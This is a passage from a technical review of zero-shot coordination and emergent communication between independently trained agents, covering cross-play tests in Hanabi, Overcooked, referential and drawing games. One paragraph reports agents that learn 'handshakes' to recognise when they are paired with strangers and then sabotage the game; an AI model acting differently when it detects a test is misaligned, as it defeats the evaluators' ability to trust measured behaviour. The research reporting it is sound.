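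Wolski and colleagues reply that zero-shot coordination assumes the designers have agreed on an algorithm, so the inter-algorithm problem does not arise. Off-belief learning's scores of 24.2 and 1.0 are similar to the case of the 0.9 lever, which is the best choice only if the partner's designer follows the same rule.

*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) adds an objection to the goal of working with any partner that does well in self-play. In Hanabi, few such partners are suitable for coordinating with strangers. SAD agents average only 4.5 points with other SAD agents, and no single policy could match all of their private codes.

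The pool therefore limits the score that any agent can reach with it, and that limit may be low. In the costly two-box game, suppose that self-play leaves 70% of receivers with code X and 30% with code Y. A sender that uses X earns 0.85 with the first group and −0.15 with the second, or 0.55 on average. No other way of signalling does better against this pool. The same sender would earn 0.85 if every receiver came from a rule that reliably finds X, so its lower score is due to the receivers' training, not its own. Lucas and Allen's best score of 7.4 in the last column might likewise be close to the highest that any agent could achieve with those partners.

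The make-up of the pool also affects the ranking. Lucas and Allen warn that inter-algorithm scores from different pools are not comparable, and that a pool can favour one family of methods. Of the 104 agents they borrowed, 74 used SAD. An agent trained with SAD and the auxiliary task was therefore paired with many similar agents that counted as "other algorithms", while an off-belief agent was paired with none. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) used a pool that also included hand-written bots, and a version of off-belief learning averaged 13.5 there instead of 5.2.

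A partner from another algorithm can be easier to work with than one from the same algorithm. Yu and colleagues trained agents with VDN, another self-play algorithm, and these averaged 7.70 with one another but 9.97 with agents from two other algorithms. They argue that an agent does well when its new partner resembles its training partner, whatever method produced the new partner. They measured resemblance as the share of decisions on which the two partners would choose the same action. In 900 pairings of 30 agents, this measure's correlation with the score ranged from 0.874 to 0.905, depending on the agent's algorithm. A tester could use the same measure to check whether the different algorithms in a pool produced agents that play differently.

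Cross-play scores between agents trained with the same algorithm, preferably across several implementations, suit designers who are choosing a shared training method. A company whose agent will meet existing products needs scores with those products, or with agents that behave like them. An average score over published agents helps the company only if its future partners resemble those agents.

### Trials with people

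Hu and colleagues called cross-play a "cheap proxy" for play with people. They reasoned that if agents from separate runs of one method cannot coordinate with each other, they are unlikely to coordinate with agents from another process, let alone with humans. The inference from separate runs to other processes can fail, since VDN and SAD agents both did better with agents from other algorithms than with agents from separate runs of their own, although none of their scores was high.

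Hu and colleagues tested the link with people by recruiting 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an other-play agent and one with the downloaded self-play agent, in varying order and without any information about either. Two people played each deck, one with each agent, so an unlucky deck would affect both agents.

Teams with the other-play agent averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% for teams with the self-play agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, worse on three and equally well on two. If neither agent were better, a result this favourable to other-play would occur 0.4% of the time.

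The trial is good evidence that casual players did better with this other-play agent than with this self-play agent. It is weaker evidence about the two methods, because it tested only one agent from each. It also shows that a cross-play score can fail to predict poor results with people. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with other seeds, only about one point below the other-play method's average of 22.07, but with people it scored 6.6 points lower than the other-play agent.

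In a later trial, Siu and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play three games with an other-play agent and three with SmartBot, a hand-written program that follows common human conventions. They found no significant difference in score, but the players clearly preferred SmartBot. A same-method test could not have predicted this, because it would have paired SmartBot only with copies of itself, which all follow the same rules.

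Trials like this are slow: each session took 1.5 to 2.5 hours, although payments to participants totalled only $350. The 2025 study by Siu and colleagues analysed data from 241 people, who each played eight games and could earn up to $30.

The choice of human partners matters as much as the choice of artificial ones. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) compared two AI agents with human experts who had each played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. Both agents did better than the experts when paired with a diverse range of unfamiliar players, but the experts had a clear lead when the partners were other experts. A trial that recruited only experts might therefore have led to the opposite conclusion, although the groups were small and the standard errors large.

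### Simulated people

Models of human players make such tests easier to repeat. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained networks to imitate the moves in 101,096 two-player Hanabi games from an online site. Players trained by imitation alone scored zero in 11% to 18% of games with copies of themselves. The researchers then improved them by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from the imitated style, and the share fell to 0.1% or less.

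The resulting "human proxies" stay on a server. A research team registers its experiment in advance and gets one run of 1,000 games, so it can't train its agent on the test partners. Dizdarević and colleagues checked the proxies against held-out records of human games but left direct play with people to future work. The players in their data all used strategies from one family, the H-group conventions, so the proxies represent online enthusiasts better than they represent the general public.

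### The partners that recent papers use

Recent papers often report several of these tests. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, trained ten seeds of each method and tested them with four kinds of partner: other seeds of the same method, agents from other zero-shot methods, human proxies, and 40 people. They call the test with other methods "held-out cross-play". Their method trains an agent with partners that learn to avoid certain situations and so find different ways to do the task.

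In one of the study's games, four agents score by going to four different destinations. Agents trained by plain self-play earned 990 with their own partners but only 77 with agents from other seeds. Agents trained by the new method earned 982 with their own partners and 957 with agents from other seeds. In the kitchen game Overcooked, the new method had the highest same-method cross-play score on all four layouts in the main comparison, and it also did best with the proxies and with real people on all five layouts tested.

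The gap between self-play and cross-play scores would have been a worse guide than the cross-play score itself. On one Overcooked layout, the new method scored 246 in self-play and 168 in cross-play, a gap of 78. Fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with a population of earlier agents, had a gap of only 4 but a lower cross-play score of 107.

Other papers focus on one kind of partner. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) pairs each Hanabi agent with 40 agents not trained for zero-shot coordination, as in the last column of Lucas and Allen's table. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) emphasise trials with real people. Their agent trains with a single partner across a huge number of tasks, so they also test whether it can work with new partners on new problems.

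### Predicting success with people

The Hanabi studies let us compare same-method scores with scores from simulated humans. Hu and colleagues (2021) used Clone Bot, a simple imitation of human players, and Dizdarević and colleagues used the stronger proxies. In the table, "level" is the number of times the researchers repeated off-belief training, each time starting from the previous result. K-level reasoning is a variant of the cognitive hierarchy.

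| Training method | Same method, other seeds | With Clone Bot | With human proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 2.52 | 0.83 | – |
| K-level reasoning | 17.17 | 13.03 | – |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.85 | 13.56 | – |
| Other-play | 21.77 | 8.55 | 13.91 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 16.76 | 21.04 |

The methods with the lowest and highest same-method cross-play scores also had the lowest and highest scores with Clone Bot. Hu and colleagues take this as support for the hypothesis that progress on zero-shot coordination carries over to people. But other-play beat k-level reasoning by 4.6 points in same-method cross-play and scored 4.5 points lower with Clone Bot. Its agents learned the same convention across seeds, based on rank hints, which raised their scores with one another but did not help with a partner that expected a different one.

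Other-play's average score with the human proxies also obscures how much its results varied. Its median score was 19, but some very bad games lowered the mean to 13.91. In that test, a team that loses all its lives scores zero.

In Hanabi, inter-algorithm scores have been a worse guide to human partners than same-algorithm scores, although they look like a more demanding test. Off-belief learning came last in Lucas and Allen's pool but first among the methods that Dizdarević and colleagues tested with proxies for human players in two-player games. Siu and colleagues (2025) compared several scores with people's ratings of their AI teammates. When they left out a bot that moved at random, the correlation with ratings was 0.234 for same-algorithm cross-play, 0.168 for self-play and 0.047 for inter-algorithm cross-play. The last correlation was not statistically significant.

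Even the highest of these correlations is weak, and it is based on only five kinds of trained agent, three of which were versions of off-belief learning. The ratings also measure how people felt about a teammate rather than how well the team did, and their correlation with the score the human and the agent achieved together was only 0.203.

Same-method cross-play is therefore most useful for screening. A score near zero is a good reason not to pay for a human trial, but a high score does not show that people will understand the agent. A method that leads another by a few points may also fall behind it when the agents play with people.

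The link is probably weaker still in referential games with arbitrary messages. A human learns something from a Hanabi hint about blue cards, even if the agent meant more by it. In the costly two-box game, agents trained by a good rule may all use message 1 for the red box and succeed every time with agents from other seeds. But a person who receives message 1 can work out its meaning only if they know that red boxes are more common and that message 1 carries a smaller penalty, and expect the sender to have combined those facts.

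## Why an unfamiliar partner is an out-of-distribution test

The receiver in a cross-play test has to read messages from a sender that played no part in its training, whether that sender comes from another seed or another laboratory. Bullard and colleagues called cross-play "an instance of out-of-distribution testing" in their 2020 study of agents that signal by moving, and made the same point in the 2021 paper that introduced QED. An out-of-distribution test uses cases from a different distribution than the training cases, such as night-time photographs for a classifier that learned from daytime ones. The change is less obvious in a referential game, because the intents, the messages and even the frequency of each message can be the same with a new partner as with the training partner.

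### What a receiver learns from one sender

In each round, the game picks intent g with probability p(g), and the sender answers with message m with probability π(m | g). The receiver therefore learns from pairs that come up with probability p(g) π(m | g). Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, derive the best possible receiver for a given sender:

ρ*(g | m) = p(g) π(m | g) / Σ p(g′) π(m | g′),

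where the sum runs over all intents g′. This is Bayes' rule, and it gives the probability of each intent once the message has arrived. The formula contains π, so even a perfect receiver has only learned how one sender talks.

A new sender has a different policy, π′. The intents are as common as before, but pairs of intent g and message m now occur with probability p(g) π′(m | g), and the correct reading of each message changes too. This shift makes cross-play an out-of-distribution test for the receiver.

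Rita and colleagues also show that a pair's average loss splits into two parts:

loss = H(G | M) + E [ KL( ρ*(· | m) ‖ ρ(· | m) ) ].

H(G | M) is the uncertainty about the intent that remains after even the best receiver has read the message. It is zero when every intent has its own message. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the best reading of this sender's messages and the actual receiver's reading, ρ. Rita and colleagues use the formula to study partners that train together, but it holds for any sender and receiver. When a stranger has a perfect code, H(G | M) is zero, so all of the loss comes from the receiver interpreting the messages as if a different sender had sent them.

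### The same messages with different meanings

Protocols A and C from the earlier four-intent game show how little of this the receiver can see.

| | Message a | Message b | Message c | Message d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency with either sender | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Meaning from sender A | Intent 1 | Intent 2 | Intent 3 | Intent 4 |
| Meaning from sender C | Intent 4 | Intent 1 | Intent 2 | Intent 3 |

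When sender C replaces sender A, receiver A gets the same four messages equally often but misreads all of them. Suppose receiver A has learned to give 97% probability to the intent sender A means by each message and 1% to each of the other three. Its average loss is −ln 0.97 = 0.03 with sender A and −ln 0.01 = 4.61 with sender C. A receiver that ignored the message and gave every intent 25% would have an average loss of 1.39. Receiver A is 97% confident with both senders, so its confidence can't be used to detect the misreading.

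In machine learning, "covariate shift" means that the inputs change but each input keeps its correct answer, as with the night-time photographs. "Concept shift" means that the correct answer to the same input changes. Replacing sender A with sender C causes only concept shift, so software that checks for unusual inputs would find none.

When some intents are more common than others, message frequencies differ between senders. If intent 1 comes up 70% of the time and the others 10% each, sender A mostly sends a and sender C mostly sends b. After many rounds, a receiver could count messages and infer that b now means intent 1, but the counts would not distinguish the three rarer intents. A zero-shot test also scores the first message, before the receiver has any messages to count.

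Feedback can reveal the change too. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* describes a 16-round game in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and takes one of four actions. Bob sees the action and either guesses the number, for +1 if right and −1 if wrong, or passes for 0. One pair may use actions A, B, C and D for the numbers in order, while another swaps B and C. If Bob from one pair plays with Alice from the other and always guesses, he is right about 1 and 4 and wrong about 2 and 3, so he averages 0, the same as if he had passed every time. The game reveals the number after each round, so Bob can notice the mismatch, but only after he has guessed wrong or passed on a number that his own code would have misread.

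### New objects with a familiar partner

*Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) distinguishes zero-shot communication about unseen data from zero-shot communication with unseen agents. Most evaluations of referential games cover only unseen data, since they keep the training partner and change the objects.

In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018), a typical case, speakers had to describe objects that were not in the training set. In one test, almost all of their messages were new as well, but the listeners still chose correctly 81.6% of the time, which the paper treats as evidence of structure in the messages. *Emergent Communication at Scale* (2022) evaluates generalisation, robustness to noisy inputs, and how easily agents can learn new tasks from the language.

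Researchers usually look for compositionality, a structure in which parts of a message stand for parts of its meaning. Suppose each object is a red or blue box or ball. The first symbol gives the colour (1 for red, 2 for blue) and the second gives the shape (1 for box, 2 for ball). If training leaves out the blue ball, a receiver that has learned what each symbol means in each position can still read 22 correctly the first time.

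Another training run may learn the same code with 1 and 2 swapped throughout. That code is just as compositional, and the sender and receiver from each run score 100% together on the new object, the blue ball. But the second run's sender describes the blue ball as 11, so a receiver from the original run picks the red box. When the sender and receiver come from different runs, they score 0% on every object.

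Topographic similarity, the standard measure of compositionality, gives both codes the same score. It is the correlation between how much two objects differ and how much their messages differ, and swapping two symbols everywhere leaves the differences between messages unchanged.

Generalising to new objects is hard by itself. Rita and colleagues used objects with six attributes, each with ten possible values, and trained on only 4,000 of the million combinations. With the usual method, in which speaker and listener learn continuously together, the pairs reconstructed more than 99% of the training objects. To test the language on unseen objects, Rita and colleagues then trained a new listener on the speaker's messages about the training objects. This listener got an average of 58% of the attributes of the unseen objects right.

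The split loss traces the fault to the listener. The speaker soon produced unambiguous messages even for unseen objects, but the original listener got worse at reading these while it kept improving on the training set. Rita and colleagues then retrained the listener from scratch after every speaker update, stopping before it overfit. With this change, a fresh listener scored 95%, and topographic similarity rose from 0.22 to 0.39. That listener was new to the speaker, but it had trained on the speaker's code before the test, so the 95% doesn't measure how well the two would communicate without that training.

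*Self-play for Data Efficient Language Acquisition* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2020) found that high accuracy on new objects can hide a mismatch even within one pair of agents. When the two agents trained together, one always spoke and the other always listened, but each also practised both roles by itself. On unseen combinations of attributes, one version scored 96.7% in the usual roles and 96.3% with the roles reversed. Yet the same word referred to different attributes depending on which agent was speaking. The messages also never distinguished between shapes, probably because colour and style were usually enough to pick out the target.

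A pair can share a private code without joint training. In *CoDraw* (2017), a "Teller" describes a scene and a "Drawer" tries to reproduce it. Two simple agents that looked up examples in the same training data did better than people, because the data served as their codebook. *CoDraw* therefore proposes "crosstalk", an early relative of cross-play, which splits the training data in half and tests a Teller built from one half with a Drawer built from the other.

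### Experiments that measure both

Kim measured generalisation to new images and to new partners in agents that communicate by drawing. In the smallest version, each agent's sender trained only with its own receiver, and training stopped once the agent reached a set accuracy on images it had not trained on. Kim then paired senders with receivers from other runs. The receiver chose from ten candidates, so guessing would score 0.10.

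| Images | New images, own receiver | New images, stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.95 | 0.229 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.60 | 0.157 |

Accuracy on new images is a poor guide to accuracy with strangers here. When Kim trained groups of 256 agents on the digits and stopped them at the same 0.95, they scored 0.898 with strangers. Both methods would have received the same score if Kim had reported only the result on new images. Kim suggests that the two kinds of generalisation may be connected, but leaves a formal account to future work.

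Other studies change both the objects and the partners, but let the new partners learn first. In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023) added small communication layers to seven existing image networks. With the larger of two message sizes, pairs with different image networks identified 99.2% of targets from familiar categories and 82.2% from unfamiliar ones, compared with 1.6% for guessing. The researchers then froze a trained pair or group and taught its code to a newcomer. Every newcomer scored at least 90% with the larger messages. This shows that outsiders can learn the code quickly, which matters if a developer can retrain an agent before using it. However, no newcomer had to understand a message without training.

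*To Populate is To Regulate* (2019) pairs a speaker and a listener from different populations, keeps the parts of their networks that process images, and replaces the parts that handle language with untrained ones. The pair then develops a new code for images that neither agent has seen. Because the agents' old codes are gone, the experiment measures whether they process images in compatible ways.

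The two kinds of generalisation may still share a cause. Rita and colleagues improved performance on new objects by stopping the listener from fitting its speaker too closely. *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication* (Michel, Rita and colleagues, 2023) found that receivers adapt to the particular senders they meet, and that limiting this improves communication with agents that were not their training partners. However, some of those agents may have been linked through common partners, so the result does not establish that limiting adaptation would help agents from separate runs.

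### Unfamiliar partners lead to unfamiliar situations

In a game with one message, the receiver's input comes from a short, fixed list, but in a longer game each agent's actions affect what the other sees next. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation* points out that training maximises the average reward over the sequences of events that training partners produce together. Playing with a new partner produces different sequences, and neural networks often behave unpredictably on inputs they have not seen. A new partner can therefore cause covariate shift as well as concept shift.

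*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small game, the Button Game, to separate the two. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button controls two numbered light bulbs, and the pet determines whether the even or the odd one lights up. Bob sees the lit bulb and guesses the pet. Bob can always guess correctly by checking whether the bulb's number is even or odd, whichever button Alice presses.

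Ten pairs trained by self-play still failed when Alices and Bobs from different pairs were matched. Each Bob had learned to respond only to the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner. This wider experience was enough because the pairs' codes did not conflict.

Gessler and colleagues then looked for the same problem in the kitchen game Overcooked. They had ten separately trained agents play together, saved every tenth situation from those games, and let each agent practise from the saved situations with its own partner. They repeated this ten times during training. In the table, the first three kitchens come from the original game and the other three from OvercookedV2, in which one cook knows the recipe and has to communicate it to the other.

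| Kitchen | Standard, own partner | Standard, strangers | Saved situations, own partner | Saved situations, strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 | −12 | 165 | −16 |
| Test Time Simple | 145 | −81 | 161 | −55 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 | 36 | 170 | 112 |

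Practice in unfamiliar situations recovered much of the loss in the original kitchens. The effect is clearest in Forced Coordination, where the gap fell from 61 to 8. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked mostly tests whether agents can handle unfamiliar situations, and is therefore a poor benchmark for zero-shot coordination. But a gap of 71 remained in Coordination Ring, so conflicting habits may matter there too.

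Practice did little or nothing in two of the new kitchens. Self-play agents had invented signals, such as placing a certain ingredient on the counter, that strangers misread. Wider experience did help in Demo Cook Simple, perhaps because a cook who knows the recipe can show it there by putting the right ingredient in the pot. A stranger can partly understand that action without having learned a convention.

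The saved situations are useful for diagnosis, but they come from games between the designers' agents, so designers working apart could not collect them. Practising from the same collection may also have made the ten agents more alike.

A longer game gives an agent a chance to notice that its partner is new. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes how this can happen when researchers try to produce varied conventions by rewarding agents for scoring badly with earlier agents. The agents see different things in self-play and cross-play, so they can learn to recognise cross-play, using signals the paper calls "handshakes", and then sabotage the game. Two such agents may score close to zero together even if their conventions are similar.

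Games that combine movement with a separate message channel have both problems. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* tests agents with unfamiliar partners in two such games, Predator-Prey and Find-Goal, and calls the results "far from optimal".

### Signalling with a robot arm

In Bullard and colleagues' 2020 study, the set of intents was fixed, but the messages were new in almost every detail. The sender communicated by moving a simulated four-jointed robot arm in five steps. The receiver watched the movement and named one of up to ten intents, such as "yes", "no", "turn left" or "come here". The researchers added noise to the movements so that a pair could not rely on tiny differences between movements.

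Training penalised the agents for the energy their joints used, and the intents followed a Zipf distribution. As in the games that penalise messages, the agents should therefore use the least energy for the most common intent, so an unfamiliar partner could in principle infer the intent from the energy alone.

Bullard and colleagues trained agents with both the energy penalty and the unequal frequencies, with only one of the two, and with neither. With ten intents, all four versions communicated almost perfectly with their training partners. The penalty cut energy use by several orders of magnitude, but none of the versions, with or without it, worked immediately with unfamiliar receivers.

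A simpler version with five intents and ten separate actions shows the same pattern. Five pairs trained without an energy penalty scored 0.97 with their own partners and 0.15 with strangers. Five pairs trained with the penalty also scored 0.97 with their own partners, but 0.58 with strangers. Always guessing the most common intent would have scored 0.44. The 0.58 is uncertain because individual pairings varied widely and self-play agents in the 2021 study averaged only 0.42 on a similar task.

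### The third-party observer

The failure with the robot arm could have happened because the senders had nothing in common or because the receivers missed a pattern that the senders shared. To find out which, Bullard and colleagues froze ten trained agents and trained a new receiver, the third-party observer, to name intents by watching eight of the senders. They then tested it on the other two.

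They varied what the observer could see. In some tests it saw the whole movement, and in others only a single number, the energy used. They also varied what the senders' original partners had seen during training. Finally, they pretrained some senders to use little energy for every intent before any communication began. These are the results for ten intents, where always naming the commonest would score 0.34:

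| Original partner saw | Observer saw | No pretraining | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole movement | Whole movement | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Whole movement | Energy only | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Energy only | Whole movement | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Energy only | Energy only | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The paper's introduction summarises the results as 34%, 35% and 61%. The first two are no better than always guessing the most common intent. The introduction attributes the 61% to a combination that includes pretraining, but the detailed results list 0.61 for senders without pretraining and 0.56 for senders with it, so pretraining does not explain the best score. It did make a large difference in one case, where both the partner and the observer saw whole movements.

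So the senders did share a pattern, but the observer could usually use it only when it saw nothing but energy. With two intents, an observer that saw only energy scored between 0.97 and 0.999, while one that saw whole movements scored between 0.66 and 0.75, against a baseline of 0.67. With five intents, the energy-only observer scored between 0.60 and 0.76, and the one that saw whole movements never beat the baseline of 0.44.

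Part of the remaining error came from the senders. During training with five intents, the most common one almost always kept the lowest energy, but the fourth and fifth kept changing places. The wrong order uses little extra energy when two intents are almost equally common, so separate senders could finish training with those two in opposite orders.

The observer's task is easier than an ordinary first meeting because it has already watched eight other senders trained with the same method. Its scores depend on only two test senders, and the results for ten intents have no error bars. The study shows that separately trained senders can share a readable pattern, but it provides much less evidence that a receiver will find the pattern by itself.

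### Do the test partners come from another distribution?

One could object that cross-play is an in-distribution test. The same learning rule produces the test senders and the receiver's own partner, so from the designer's point of view they belong to the same distribution, like training and held-out photographs from one camera. Wolski and colleagues found almost no extra loss even when partners came from other implementations of the rule, at least for other-play in one card game.

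The objection is correct about the learning rule but not about the agent. Running the rule a hundred times produces a sample of a hundred senders, but the receiver trains with only one of them, so every message it learns from has that sender's meaning. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sorts tests by whether an agent trains in a single version of its environment, a small set of versions, or the full range. If the partner counts as part of the environment, self-play trains the agent on a single version and cross-play tests it on the full range.

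The third-party observer falls between these cases. For a receiver trained with eight senders, a ninth trained by the same method is a new example of a familiar kind. Adding training partners can therefore make an out-of-distribution test an in-distribution one, though the receiver may still fail it.

To see why, suppose a receiver in the four-intent game could train with an unlimited number of senders from one learning rule. The best it could learn is an average reading,

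ρ̄(g | m) = p(g) π̄(m | g) / Σ p(g′) π̄(m | g′),

where π̄(m | g) is the chance that a randomly chosen sender uses message m for intent g. If messages are free and every relabelling of a code is equally likely, this chance is ¼ for every message and every intent. It cancels, which leaves ρ̄(g | m) = p(g). No test sender is out of distribution any longer, and the receiver can still only guess.

In ordinary distribution shift, such as when a classifier is shown a photograph of a dog at night, the photograph still shows a dog, and a better classifier could recognise it. The same is true of the Button Game, because the even and odd bulbs mean the same thing whoever presses the button. But message b means intent 2 from sender A and intent 1 from sender C, so no fixed reading of b is right for both. A fixed reading can be right for strangers only if something leads the senders to the same code,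 such as message costs that every designer's agents face.

### What this means for reading a score

Agents can get a high cross-play score in two ways. The receiver may cope with unfamiliar codes, or the learning rule may produce the same code in every run, so that the receiver never meets an unfamiliar one. QED succeeded in the second way, because every run matched common intents to low-energy actions. Its score therefore doesn't show that its agents can handle a sender with another code. That ability can't be assumed, because Hanabi agents trained with off-belief learning did well with one another but badly with agents trained by other algorithms.

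A low score should be diagnosed before anyone tries to fix it. The split loss suggests doing this by freezing the unfamiliar sender and training a new receiver on its messages. If the new receiver also fails, the messages do not carry enough information. If it succeeds, they do, and the original receiver was interpreting them as if they came from another sender. More training on new objects with the same partner would not fix that, so the next step is to find out whether the game gives separate senders any reason to choose the same code.

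In a longer game, the tester can also place an agent and its own training partner in situations saved from games between independently trained agents. If the pair fails there too, at least part of the low cross-play score comes from unfamiliar situations, and training on a wider range of them may help. If the pair does well, conflicting conventions are the more likely cause.

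## Training agents whose signals strangers can read

The easiest response to a low cross-play score would be to translate between the agents' codes without retraining the agents. If agents from two training runs have learned the same code with the symbols swapped, a short table of equivalents would let them communicate.

*Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (Chauhan and Bera, 2026) tested cross-play on a task in which a flying observer sees which of four sectors holds a goal and a ground vehicle has to drive there. The observer can send one of four symbols at each step. Agents from 25 training runs scored 0.980 with their own partners and 0.144 with partners from other runs. The best scripted driver that received no messages scored 0.242, so the vehicles would have done better by ignoring an unfamiliar observer.

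Four symbols can be matched with four others in only 24 ways, so a symbol-for-symbol translation would be easy to find if one existed. But the best translation Chauhan and Bera could construct left at least 77% of the gap in place, so the codes must differ in more than the names of their symbols.

Designers could also agree on a code and build it in. In another of Chauhan and Bera's tasks, two robot arms hold one object, and only one arm knows where it should go. The agents rarely found a good code by themselves. When they had to invent their own four-symbol code, they scored 0.562, hardly better than the 0.494 they scored without messages. A hand-written four-symbol code scored 0.936. The agents could use and keep a good code, reaching 0.857 when they started with a receiver already trained on the hand-written one.

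Sharing a codebook or a trained receiver is the sensible choice when one organisation can reach every designer. Zero-shot communication rules out such sharing, so the methods below try to make agents from separate training runs compatible without either.

### Groups of agents that draw

Kim changed both the messages and the number of training partners. The sender's message is a drawing of 20 straight strokes, and the ten candidate pictures include one from each class. The drawing program is differentiable, so training can calculate how moving a stroke would change the receiver's error and adjust the sender accordingly.

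Each agent has its own sender and receiver. The agents train in groups, where every sender practises with every receiver, including its own, and never meets an agent from another group. Kim trained 16 groups of each size and then measured zero-shot mutual intelligibility (ZMI), the chance that a receiver picks the right picture when the drawing comes from another group. With M groups of N agents,

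ZMI = 1/(M(M − 1)N²) Σ P(correct | sender n in group g, receiver n′ in group g′),

where the sum covers every sender and receiver from different groups. The 16 groups give 16 × 15 = 240 ordered pairings. Two groups of 256 agents have 65,536 possible sender-receiver pairs, so Kim tested randomly chosen pairs until the estimate was accurate to about 1%.

| Images | Agents per group | Within the group | With other groups |
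|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1 | 0.95 | 0.229 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 256 | 0.95 | 0.898 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1 | 0.60 | 0.157 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 64 | 0.60 | 0.460 |

For digits, the median pairing of large groups scored 0.974, well above the mean of 0.898, so a minority of pairings must have done much worse than the rest.

The scores within groups are constant because Kim stopped training each group when its accuracy on held-out images reached a fixed level. With the same number of updates for every agent, those in large groups would have had less practice with each partner, and with the same practice for every sender-receiver pair, they would have trained far more overall. Because all groups stopped at the same accuracy, the higher ZMI of large groups can't be due to being better at the game itself.

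The training a group needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents, although the number of pairs grows with the square of that number. Kim takes this as evidence that agents don't learn a separate code for each partner. The result also means that each agent needs about as much training in a large group as in a small one.

To test whether network size could explain the benefit of larger groups, Kim made the networks four to five times larger with only one agent per group. This did not systematically raise ZMI. The benefit persisted with different stopping levels, with 10 or 30 strokes, and with five candidates, although these checks went only up to 32 agents. It also appeared with photographs of faces, where both agents saw the same picture.

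ZMI rose far more slowly when many senders trained with a single receiver, or many receivers with a single sender, than in groups where both sides varied. Kim suggests that the lone agent acts as an anchor, because all its partners can adapt to its quirks.

As groups grew, the drawings within a group became more varied, while drawings from different groups became more alike. To find out what the drawings were converging on, Kim made reference drawings by training a sender without a receiver, only to produce drawings that an image classifier processed in much the same way as the original pictures. Agents from larger groups drew more like these references, and agents whose drawings were further from them were harder for strangers to understand. The correlations ranged from −0.50 to −0.74.

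These correlations combine agents from groups of every size, so anything else that changes with group size could have contributed. A more direct test would reward small groups for visual resemblance and then pair them with strangers. The drawings also still look highly abstract to people. Every group used the same network design, so whatever the groups have in common may be easy to detect only for networks like theirs.

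### Larger groups with arbitrary symbols

Suppose Kim's agents had ten free symbols instead of drawings, and each group agreed on a code. The permutation argument for single pairs also applies to groups, so two groups of any size would understand each other one time in ten on average. A large group can remove habits peculiar to one pair, but not a convention that everyone in the group follows. Spanish and Mandarin each have hundreds of millions of speakers, but that doesn't help speakers of one understand the other.

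Earlier studies of population size mostly used symbols. Kim traces them to 2019 and cites *Emergent Communication at Scale* as finding that larger groups bring diminishing returns. By Kim's account, that study tested agents on new inputs with partners they had trained with, not with strangers. Experiments with people have found that larger communities develop more systematic languages, but two systematic languages can still have entirely different words.

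With drawings, some codes are better than others, because a drawing that resembles its subject gives even a new partner a clue to its meaning. Drawing alone was not enough, since single agents scored 0.229. Kim did not run the same experiment with symbols, so the case that large groups need a visual medium rests on the permutation argument, not a direct comparison.

Another approach also makes the symbols less arbitrary. *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2021) gave agents a fixed set of tokens taken from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together. The agents also saw 100 images paired with the right token. The listener then read a description written by a person and chose between two images. It was right 70% of the time for kinds of image it had trained on and 56% for new kinds, where guessing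 would score 50%. An agent that knows only ten unrelated symbols cannot represent such a description.

Tucker and colleagues' results are evidence about communication with people rather than cross-play, because they did not pair agents from separate runs. The common ground is human language, which the designers supplied through the embeddings and the examples.

### Teaching a code before using it

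An agent could also explain its code at the start of a conversation. In *Channel Randomisation Methods for Zero-Shot Communication* (2024), Cope and Schoots built a small game that allows this. In each of three practice rounds, a teacher and a student see the same observation, and the teacher sends one of five symbols. In the final round, only the teacher sees the observation, and the student has to name it from the symbol. There are three possible observations, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

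In ordinary training, the two agents settle on a fixed code, so the student never needs to learn it from the practice rounds. Six agents trained this way played perfectly with their own partners but scored 0.39 in 30 meetings with strangers.

One of Cope and Schoots's remedies, channel permutation, shuffles the symbols on their way from teacher to student. Each game uses a new shuffle, which stays fixed until the game ends. Symbol 4 may arrive as 2 in one game and 5 in the next, so a student cannot memorise its meaning and has to remember which symbol arrived with which observation in the practice rounds. Agents trained this way scored 0.96 with strangers.

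Channel permutation is close to other-play applied to the names of the messages. In a game with a single free message, it would force the receiver to guess what the message meant. It works here because the student sees the code in use before having to rely on it.

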